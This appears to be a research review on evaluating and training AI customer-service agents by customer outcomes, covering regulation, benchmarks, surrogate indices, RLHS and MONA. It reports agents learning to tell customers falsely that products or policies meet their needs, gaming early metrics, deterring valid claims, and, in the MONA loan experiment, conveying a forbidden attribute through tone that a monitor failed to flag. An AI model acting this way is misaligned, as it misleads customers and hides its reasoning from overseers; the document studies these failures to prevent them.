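| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms with retail customers | Four outcomes, which firms define in detail and monitor | Covers a firm's agent, including one that a vendor supplies |
| US suitability rule | Brokers, mostly for customers outside Regulation Best Interest | Whether the broker had a reasonable basis for the recommendation | Covers a broker's agent |
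| US Regulation Best Interest | Brokers who recommend securities to retail customers | The recommendation, when the broker makes it | Covers a broker's agent; unsettled for unregistered developers |
| US fiduciary duty | Investment advisers | The adviser's conduct throughout the relationship | Covers an adviser's agent; unsettled for unregistered developers |
| US unfair and deceptive practice laws | Most companies | Whether the company misled customers or harmed them unfairly | Covers agents in general |

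### California's route to a person

California will instead let customers decide when they need a person. According to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

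The motive for the law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), is that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". Companies save money by using chatbots instead of staff, and containment scores further tempt them to keep customers away from a person. The law directly counters that temptation. At least one vendor has changed its pricing in the same direction. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

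In a letter on an earlier version of the bill, a business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), argued that it was unclear how the attorney general would measure a good-faith effort, and that fixed deadlines don't suit customer service. The enacted text partly addresses these objections. A business satisfies the requirement if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so customers could sometimes wait longer than 15 minutes without a violation. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case.

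The law will help customers who know something is wrong, such as a traveller whose chatbot keeps misunderstanding a refund request. It will do little for agent A's customers, who have no reason to ask for a person because they believe they are covered. It also won't help a patient whom a hospital's agent has wrongly reassured, because it exempts hospitals' communications about care, including appointments, referrals, billing and requests for treatment approval.

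### Insurers, and who pays for the recommendation

Insurance regulators have so far relied mainly on existing law. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the American states' regulators, adopted a model bulletin to remind insurers that their AI systems must comply with all applicable insurance laws (InsuranceNewsNet, *Insurers in the crosshairs over AI*). On that principle, an insurer would be as responsible for a false statement about flood cover from its AI agent as for one from its staff. But regulators have concentrated on how insurers use AI to choose customers and set their premiums. New York's financial regulator testified to state legislators on the same subject (Asrow, 2025, *Hearing on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

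That regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, supervises banks and insurers. Its acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June 2026 that she wanted to keep long-standing consumer protections as AI spread (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). Around the start of December, the department formally requested information about agents that give personalised financial advice, automate insurance functions or handle customer service (Insurance Journal, *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used*, 2026). It asked about uses, benefits and risks; data and training; the agents' actions and the controls on them; and cybersecurity.

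The department also wants to know who is paying when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). A regulator can answer this question without first settling what a good outcome is. The question is also promising because ASIC found in its 2005 survey that advice was much worse where there were conflicts of interest, and customers seldom notice that a chatbot is steering them.

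Payment is only one source of bad advice. An agent with no commission and no sponsor could still learn to reassure customers if its developers trained it on customer ratings. The department's questions about training could reveal this if firms explain which scores they use. For now, the department is only gathering information, which Asrow says will inform future policy. Its request places no new duty on insurers whose AI agents talk to policyholders.

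## How can an AI agent be evaluated by what happens to its customers?

Once a company has decided what counts as a good outcome, it has to find out how often its agent produces one. The main methods differ in how long they take and what they miss.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading of real transcripts | Bad advice that customers didn't notice | Whether the customer acted on the advice | Experts' time, again for every new sample |
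| Scripted test customers | False statements and wrong actions, before release | Problems nobody wrote a script for | Writing and checking the right answers |
| Hindsight ratings | Regret, including about things only the customer can judge | Harm the customer still hasn't discovered | A long wait and few replies |
| Follow-up through records | Lost money and missed illness, even if the customer never noticed | Anything outside the company's records | Linking and protecting personal data |
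| Randomised comparison of versions | Whether the agent caused the difference | Effects that are rare or come after the experiment ends | Many customers, some of whom get the worse version |

### Grading real conversations

To grade real conversations, a company draws a random sample of transcripts, removes the customers' names, and attaches the facts the agent could have looked up, such as the policy wording. Two experts score each transcript against a written standard without knowing which version of the agent produced it. A third settles disagreements, much as ASIC's analysts did with retirement plans. Without the policy wording, agent A's conversation about floods would look like excellent service. The sample has to be random because reading only complaints would miss the problems customers didn't notice.

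Two experts who each read 200 transcripts, at ten minutes per transcript, need about 67 hours in total. An AI judge is far cheaper but may grade too generously. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes; patients never talk to it. Physicians who graded the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded them, the reductions were 22% and 19%. The physicians may have missed some improvements, or GPT-4.1 may have scored advice like its own too highly, since the tool also ran on an OpenAI model.

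### Test customers with known answers

In a scripted test, the company invents the customer, so it knows the right answer. A test writer specifies what the customer wants and knows, what the company's records contain, and what the agent should say or do. A person or a language model plays the customer, and a program or a judge compares the result with the specification.

*Introducing Axlerod* (2026) describes a simple evaluation of a chatbot that helps human insurance agents look up policies. Its developers asked it the same questions in several styles of language and checked its answers against the policy records. The chatbot was right 99.3% of the time about a policy's bill plan but only 80.7% of the time when it had to identify the policy number, a weakness that a single average would have hidden.

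*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 banking tasks that depend on a library of 698 documents about products, rules and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it. An agent that froze the card as asked would fail, because the test checks only whether the bank's database ends in the correct state.

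The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the time. No agent passed all four attempts on more than 13.4% of the tasks. An agent with the same 25.5% chance on every task would pass all four attempts only 0.4% of the time, so the agents evidently handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. Giving agents the necessary documents in advance raised the best score only to 39.7%. The leading model on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since reached 51.3%.

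An agent can handle a conversation badly and still leave the database correct. When a customer only asks whether a policy covers floods, nothing in the records should change, so agent A would pass a test of the final state. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the process as well, on 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and health care. For example, when a customer reports a bank error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, American rules require the bank to say so and give the address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gives this notice. A program checked the order of events, and an AI judge checked what the agent had said, such as whether it made misleading promises.

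Across seven models, 69.3% of the runs reached the correct final state, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. Scoring the process also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the correct state more often than GPT-5.4 (77.5% against 64.2%) but passed both tests less often (13.3% against 20.8%).

One failed item, however minor, was enough to fail a run, so the 13.8% pass rate doesn't mean that all the other customers would have come to harm. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had turned the regulations into rules. An overly strict AI judge doesn't seem to explain the low pass rate. On 120 conversations that an expert also graded, the published accuracy figures imply that the judge passed 33 and the expert only 27. Their grades differed on 14 of the 120, and the researchers had used these same conversations to refine the judge, so it may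 be less accurate on new ones.

The known answers can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in an earlier airline test have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. For each banking task, Shi and colleagues had two people who hadn't written it check the answer and work through the task by hand. This is slow, but a company that skips it may mark correct work as wrong and reject a good agent.

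### A hundred floods or two hundred conversations

The flood example shows how much time a scripted test can save. Suppose the insurer's agent tells 20% of customers without flood cover that they have it. To discover this from actual floods, the insurer has to wait for them. At 1% a year, about 100 floods take 10,000 customer-years, which could mean 10,000 customers for one year or 2,000 customers for five. About 20 of the 100 flooded customers would turn out to have been given the false answer. The 95% margin of error on that share is

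1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points.

The insurer could instead run 200 scripted conversations in which a test customer without flood cover asks whether the house is protected. The margin is then

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

The contrast is greater when the insurer compares two versions of the agent. If a new version cuts the rate of false answers from 20% to 10%, then 200 scripted conversations with each version give about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 10,000 real customers on each version for a year, the insurer should expect floods to hit about 20 misled customers of the old version and 10 of the new one. Chance could easily produce such a gap, so the insurer would detect the improvement less than half the time. The chance of detecting it is even lower in practice because floods hit many homes at once.

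Two hundred conversations are too few to rule out a rare error. If the agent gives no false answer in any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 out of 100,000 customers.

The test also measures false answers rather than losses, but the insurer can use it to estimate losses. Each misled customer is £250 a year worse off than with flood cover, so if 10,000 uncovered customers ask and the agent misleads 20% of them, the expected harm is 2,000 × £250 = £500,000 a year. This assumes that customers believe the agent and would have bought cover if they had known the truth. A company can only check this with real customers. It shouldn't rely on a language model to simulate them, because Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better than their real ones.

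### The same answer for different customers

A script also has to describe the customer, because a homeowner with large savings might survive a £40,000 loss that would ruin a neighbour with none. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such differences affect a safety score.

One study used 48 questions about money and health that almost anyone might ask, modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without knowing about the clients. OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for an unspecified user and once for each client.

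The answers scored about 5 (safe) for an unspecified user, but the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, so the general score was, if anything, slightly low for that group. For clients with medium vulnerability, the answers scored about a point below the general score on health questions and almost the same on financial ones.

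Kempermann and colleagues tested whether customers would get better answers by describing their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about them. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

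No experts checked the judge's scores, which is the main weakness of the study. A judge that has just read a list of a client's misfortunes might mark down any answer, however good. Researchers could test for this by having an adviser write a good answer for each vulnerable client and checking whether the scores go back up.

The result matters for a company's agent because the agent often has access to information these models lacked, such as a customer's balance, debts and missed payments. A fair test would give that record to both the agent and the judge, and report scores for vulnerable customers separately, because an overall average can hide low scores. If a tenth of customers score 3 and the rest score 5, the average is still 4.8.

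### Asking customers again

Customers can also judge the advice themselves once they know more. Repeating the survey a year later would barely change agent A's rating, so the insurer first has to tell customers about the flood exclusion and what cover would have cost. It then asks whether they would make the same decision again and how they rate the advice.

This is the only method that measures what a decision was worth to the customer, including worry and relief. However, customers may give low ratings to sound advice that turned out badly. Asking them to judge the advice by the information available at the time reduces this problem somewhat. The insurer also has to admit its mistakes to customers to collect these ratings, which may discourage companies from using them but gives regulators a good reason to want them.

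### Following customers through the records

A company can use customer records to detect harm without relying on anyone's opinion. It decides in advance which events to count and for how long after each conversation, then looks for them in the customer's later records. An insurer might look for refused claims, a bank for fees and missed payments, and a clinic for return visits and later diagnoses.

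Each of these counts can improve for a bad reason. Refused claims fall when an agent talks customers out of valid claims, and repeat contacts fall when customers give up. An insurer should also check whether customers who used the agent claim less often than similar customers who didn't. It could find some errors the same day by using a program to compare statements about cover in every transcript with the policy, which would catch agent A's errors before the next storm.

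In health care, researchers have followed patients after an AI system influenced their treatment. Korom and colleagues followed up with Penda's patients by phone after their visits. Of the patients whose clinicians had the AI tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of almost the same tool in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*), assigning 103 clinicians to work with or without it. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

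| Measure | Odds with the tool, compared with no tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Notes record an appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Notes record an appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Patient is highly satisfied | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Treatment fails within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

Experts clearly preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the effect on treatment failure was too uncertain to tell whether the tool helped. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2% vs. 2.0%). The table shows lower odds of failure with the tool because it adjusts for the clinician and the clinic, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other.

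Several things may explain why better grades didn't bring a clear improvement in health. Treatment seldom failed in either group, which left little to improve. The experts graded notes, and a tool that reads notes may partly teach clinicians to write better ones. Clinicians often disregarded the tool. In 1,000 cases where it issued its most serious warning, they followed the advice fully in only 19.5%, and the experts thought that 71.6% of the decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A modest benefit remains possible, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

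Grading an agent's work is different from measuring what happens to its customers, which is much harder. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Comparing versions at random

Companies already run A/B tests on their agents, as Nubank did. To judge outcomes this way, a company has to keep each customer on the same version of the agent, decide in advance which result to measure and when, and count everyone it assigned, including those who left. If the groups are large enough, they should differ only in which version they used.

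The usual experiment is too short to evaluate an AI agent by what happens to its customers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 specialists, most of them from online companies, where experiments typically last three days to three months. The specialists agreed, though, that the short-term and long-term effects of a change usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

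The exceptions are more worrying for AI service agents. Reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of content, charged customers aggressively or altered prices. When Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. An agent that reassures and oversells resembles these cases more than a typical Netflix experiment. The companies were also measuring usage and revenue, so even their long-term results are weak evidence of whether customers were better off.

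### Predicting late results from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to estimate a late result without waiting for it. Let Y be the late result, S a set of early measures, and X what the company knew about the customer beforehand. Using older records in which the late result is already known, the company estimates

m(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

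the average late result for customers with those early measures and characteristics. This is the surrogate index. The company then runs a short randomised experiment, calculates the index for each customer, and takes the difference:

Estimated effect = E[m(S, X) | new version] − E[m(S, X) | old version].

In the simplest case, this method multiplies the change in each early measure by that measure's weight in the old records and adds the results.

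The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects the late result only through the early measures. Among customers with the same early measures and characteristics, the version they used must make no further difference to the late result. The method also assumes comparability, which means the old relationship between early measures and late results still holds in the experiment.

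Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first 18 months of employment, earnings and welfare payments, using the relationship between early and long-term results at three other sites. The predicted effect on average employment was 6.1 percentage points, and the true effect was 6.4. If they had assumed that the effect in the first 18 months would last, they would have predicted 11.7. The method's accuracy is impressive because Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, which might have inflated the early figures. But with only the first three months of data the prediction was 1.1, so the choice of early measures matters a great deal.

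An agent can break the assumption if it learns to change the early measures directly. Suppose that, in the insurer's old records, customers who open their policy summary within a week of the chat end up £60 a year better off on average, because some discover missing cover and buy it. A new version of the agent raises the share who open the summary from 30% to 50%, so the index predicts a gain of 0.2 × £60 = £12 a year per customer. That prediction may be right if the agent explains why the summary matters. But if the agent has learned to tell customers to open the link to finish the chat, the extra 20% of customers click without reading, and the true gain is zero.

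Customers who opened the old version of the summary are £60 better off on average, while those who opened the new version are only £36 better off, because only 30 of every 50 read it. Surrogacy requires those two figures to be equal, so it fails. Comparability also fails, because the old records no longer describe the new customers. With equal numbers of customers on each version, £9 of the £12 error comes from the loss of surrogacy and £3 from the loss of comparability, according to Athey and colleagues' formulas.

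Athey and colleagues give clickbait as a similar example, since it raises clicks on an advertisement without raising interest in the product. They recommend combining several early measures, such as clicks and time spent on the site, because a change that inflates one may not inflate the others. Sigerson and colleagues call the problem "metric gaming". Their example is a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and then sends a notification every seven days.

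The index can mislead even when nobody games it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use among loyal customers and slightly reduces it among those close to leaving. Total use rises while the company loses customers.

Despite these failures, a surrogate index can still be better than a single early number. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen directly for its revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo. But a company must run some long experiments to learn whether its index still works, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index built on one kind of change can fail on another. For example,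 an index that an insurer built by testing changes to its agent's menus may not work for changes to what the agent says about cover.

### Practical objections

By the time five years of results arrive, the company will have replaced the agent that produced them, so scripted tests and graded transcripts are better for deciding whether to release an agent. Late results are still worth collecting because the company can use them to check whether the quicker tests predict what happens to customers. An insurer that learns how many misled customers end up without cover can also use that figure when evaluating its next agent.

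It is also hard to know whether the agent caused what happened, since customers lose money and fall ill for many reasons. The best way to find out is to assign customers at random. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods without randomisation often gave biased estimates of advertising's long-term effect, sometimes in the wrong direction.

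Losing track of a few customers can leave the result of even a careful study uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues lost track of 90 patients, fewer than 1%, but nearly half as many as the 196 whose treatment failed, and 61 of the 90 were in the group with the tool. The failure rates would have been 3.4% with the tool and 2.6% without it if treatment had failed for all 90, and 2.1% and 2.0% if it had failed for none. A company can publish the same kind of range and trace a random sample of its missing customers, which narrows the range with less work than tracing all of them.

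Following people through their records intrudes on their privacy, and the customers with the most to hide may be those most at risk. Scripted tests avoid this problem because their customers are invented. For real customers, an outside body could link conversations to records and give the company only totals. Fewer customers may also refuse permission than companies fear. In the Kenyan trial, about 3% of eligible patients (322 of 10,913) refused, although people may trust a clinic more than an insurer.

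Finally, a firm that chooses its own outcomes can choose ones that make it look good, and the FCA has found firms measuring activity instead of results. The best protection is to make the firm publicly name its main outcome, the date and the comparison before any results exist, and to let someone outside the firm object. Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial with treatment failure as its main outcome. Several of them worked for Penda, but they still had to report that the main result was not significant, when they could otherwise have led with the notes.

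## Can an agent be trained on outcomes instead of approval?

A company can use outcome tests to choose which version of its agent to release. Training an agent on outcomes is harder, because training takes thousands of scored conversations and the result of any one may be years away. Liang and colleagues, who defined foresight and hindsight value, avoid the wait by simulating the result, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

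### Rating the chat after the result

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop. A customer, played by a language model, needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three televisions. The customer has to ask the agent about their features, and the agent's table sometimes leaves a feature unspecified.

In RLHS, the customer chats with the agent, then buys one of the products or nothing. A separate model then simulates what follows, for instance that the television turns out to have only 4K resolution. The customer judges the service only after seeing this, by choosing between this conversation and one with a rival shop's agent. Training pushes the agent towards the conversations that customers preferred. In the ordinary RLHF version used for comparison, the customer chooses straight after the chat. RLHS therefore still trains on approval,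 but from customers who know how the purchase turned out.

The agents were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small Meta models from 2023 and 2024. The larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the results. The researchers also simulated restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons in each setting.

To check whether customers ended up better off, they scored each decision by a fixed rule:

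- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying an unsuitable product scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another one cost $1,438 scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. For the homeowner who asks about floods, the rule would give agent C a score of 1, agent B £150 / £600 = 0.25, and agent A 0. An insurer would need its own rule, because this one ranks A below B even though A's customers lose less on average. It also gives A's customers the same score as people who sensibly bought nothing.

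With simulated customers, one agent trained with RLHF earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. The same model trained with RLHS had a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to do the shopping task in one of ten scenarios. Half used an agent trained by RLHF and half used one trained by RLHS, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

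| Measure | Agent trained by RLHF | Agent trained by RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two agents by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. Those ratings correlated significantly with utility for the RLHS agent but not for the RLHF agent. Ratings may therefore be least informative about an agent already trained on them, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

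The gap of about one star in the hindsight ratings is too large to be chance among these participants. But the study used only ten scenarios, the researchers generated the agents' replies in advance, and nobody spent their own money. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before the second rating, so this design would miss the harm done by agent A, whose customers leave without buying.

All the training feedback came from simulated customers. Liang and colleagues checked it by asking 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%.

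No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined how RLHF had changed the shopping agents. When an agent had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates of what was true seemed to change much less than its claims, so training apparently made the claims depend less on those estimates.

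### From televisions to floods

One simulated purchase is enough to check advice about whether a television has 8K resolution, but floods are so rare that one simulated year would seldom reveal whether agent A's advice was right. The simulation would therefore have to show every customer the exclusion and its expected cost.

Some results also take much longer to arrive. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that comes from stopping the simulation early. Let γ be the weight a customer gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. Simulating N years reduces the largest possible error to γ^N times its size without simulation. If γ is 0.95, ten years of simulation still leave 0.95^10, or about 60%, of that error. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a simulator for pension advice would have to cover decades, and forecasts that far ahead are poor.

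RLHS can also miss harm that the simulated customer never discovers. In the main version, customers learn only about the product they bought. One agent trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the more expensive one, which did meet the requirement. Agent B's customers are in the same position, because nobody tells them that flood cover alone costs £150. Liang and colleagues also trained a version that gives customers the full information, which brought ratings and utility closer together. An insurer could do the same by showing simulated customers every price.

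By Liang and colleagues' reasoning, even an inaccurate simulator gives the agent no reason to deceive. Utility was lower but still positive (0.12 instead of 0.18) when the agent's own small model simulated the results. But the agent can still learn to give bad advice from the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator puts the yearly chance of a flood at 0.2% instead of 1%. Going without cover then appears to cost £80 a year on average, less than the £150 premium, so training rewards advising everyone against flood cover. This happens whenever the simulated chance is below 0.375%.

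Simulated customers can also behave unlike real ones. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception. The models tended to drop it after feedback, even when the feedback addressed a different misconception, and models that were better at solving problems were less faithful to the role. A simulated homeowner might understand the flood exclusion more readily than a real one.

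Rewarding a simulator for seeming realistic doesn't solve this. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that simulators trained against an AI judge scored higher with the judge but got worse at predicting what people actually said. Training them to predict real replies worked better. Developers can also check a simulator against real behaviour. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, used 80% of a group of 7,199 real investors to calibrate its simulator and the other 20% to check the simulated investors' portfolio risk and their reactions to rising and falling markets.

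### Training on measured results

Health researchers have trained simpler systems on results from real people. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, sent Fitbit users a daily message encouraging them to be active. For some participants, an algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual number. If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walked 5,500 after a message, the reward was 0.1. Other participants received random messages, messages chosen by fixed rules based on a survey, or no messages. The main analysis covered 7,711 people.

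After one month, people whose messages came from the algorithm were walking 218 more steps a day than those who got random messages. After two months, the algorithm no longer had a statistically significant advantage over random or rule-based messages, although its group still walked 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages.

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm that chose supportive texts, using daily mood ratings as its reward. Over 60 days, depression symptoms fell by 25% on average among the 1,121 participants. But the fall did not differ significantly among people who got the algorithm's texts, people who got random texts, and people who got only the daily question about their mood. Without the comparison groups, the researchers might have credited the algorithm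 with the whole improvement.

Both algorithms chose from messages that people had written or checked, so neither could learn to lie. A bank could use the same safeguard for reminders about savings or missed payments, but an agent that answers open questions has to write its own sentences. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a longer trial, planned to last 36 weeks, with 150 cardiac patients, about half of whom will get activity suggestions from such an algorithm. With groups of about 75, the trial could easily miss a small effect.

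### A mode for long-term well-being

In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They argue for the idea without testing it, and they focus on life advice on matters such as relationships and habits rather than finance or medicine.

The proposal involves three design choices:

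- **When** to measure success. Companies now mostly use the user's reaction at the end of a turn. They could instead ask days or weeks later about regret, clarity or progress towards a goal.
- **Who** counts. Advice that pleases one user can harm other people.
- **How** the assistant should behave. Users could pick a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them, and they could always overrule it.

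An insurer would have to decide whether to contact the homeowner after a month or after ten years. It would also have to decide whether its agent may help one customer exaggerate a claim at other policyholders' expense, and whether the agent should question a decision to cancel cover.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as giving emotional support without endorsing a doubtful belief. The second uses a model that predicts the outcome from part of a conversation. This resembles a surrogate index, so an agent could learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. The third compares whole conversations by later results such as regret. The researchers would use follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once someone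 had validated them.

Critics may say that long-term results are too noisy and too private to collect. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is difficult, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives in the long run and which nobody audits. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. They also argue that changing only the product's design is not enough, because a model trained for approval will keep working against that design.

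An opt-in mode suits life advice better than insurance. Agent A's customers have no reason to think they need a franker agent, and people who ask for a coach may already be harder to mislead. A bank could reasonably let customers decide whether its agent questions their plans, but honesty about a policy exclusion should not be optional.

### The case against optimising for results

Training an agent on later outcomes gives it a reason to influence everything that affects the measurement. Suppose an insurer penalises its agent for every claim refused in the year after a chat. Out of 1,000 customers, 20 would normally claim, and the insurer would pay 16 and refuse 4. If the agent describes the claims process as long and unpleasant, perhaps only 5 claim, and the insurer pays 4 and refuses 1. The penalty falls from 4 to 1, while 12 customers go without money the insurer owed them.

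Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of strategy multi-step reward hacking, because the agent takes one step now in order to collect a reward later. Their remedy is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent considers only the reward for its current step, but part of that reward comes from an overseer who thinks ahead. In simplified notation, the two kinds of training make these quantities as large as possible:

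Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later steps, and γ discounts the later ones. A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the current step will be, made without seeing its results. An expert reading the chat about claims has no reason to approve of the gloomy description, so the agent gains nothing by giving it.

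Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and artificial loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

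With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income left. The monitor almost never flagged this. The agent trained with MONA did not learn to do this. It scored lower, but about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

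The researchers also tested approval that depended on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and scored the rewritten application by the quality of that decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues present this experiment as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and RLHS also scores a conversation by a simulated result.

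But MONA doesn't solve the problem RLHS was designed for. "You are covered" is a single false statement that earns its reward immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent this kind of sycophancy. They would rely on better methods for judging individual steps. MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, so they did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. Today's agents are far more capable, so that judgement may need revisiting.

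MONA and customer ratings both rely on approval given before the result is known, but an expert overseer is much better placed to predict that result than a customer. The customer's forecast comes partly from the agent, whereas the expert can read the policy, look up flood statistics, take a week and consult colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by misleading the expert. Expert approval also doesn't remove the risk of paternalism, since an overseer who dislikes risky spending could reward an agent for obstructing it.

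In a large training run, a reward model would also have to stand in for the experts. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. An agent trained with ideal approval completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. An agent trained with the best learned approval never cheated, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might do better.

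### Mixed designs

A company can combine outcomes, expert judgement and customer ratings in several ways.

| Design | What training rewards | How the company uses outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHS | Approval after a simulated result | It simulates them | Errors in the simulator |
| Outcomes for releases only | Expert or customer approval | It compares finished versions | Slow, and a version that exploits the measure can still win |
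| Expert-graded rewards | A high score on an expert standard, usually from an AI grader | It checks whether the standard predicts them | The agent learns what the grader likes |
| Ratings for tone alone | High ratings, among answers that pass a check for accuracy | It checks whether the approved answers help | Tone can mislead too |

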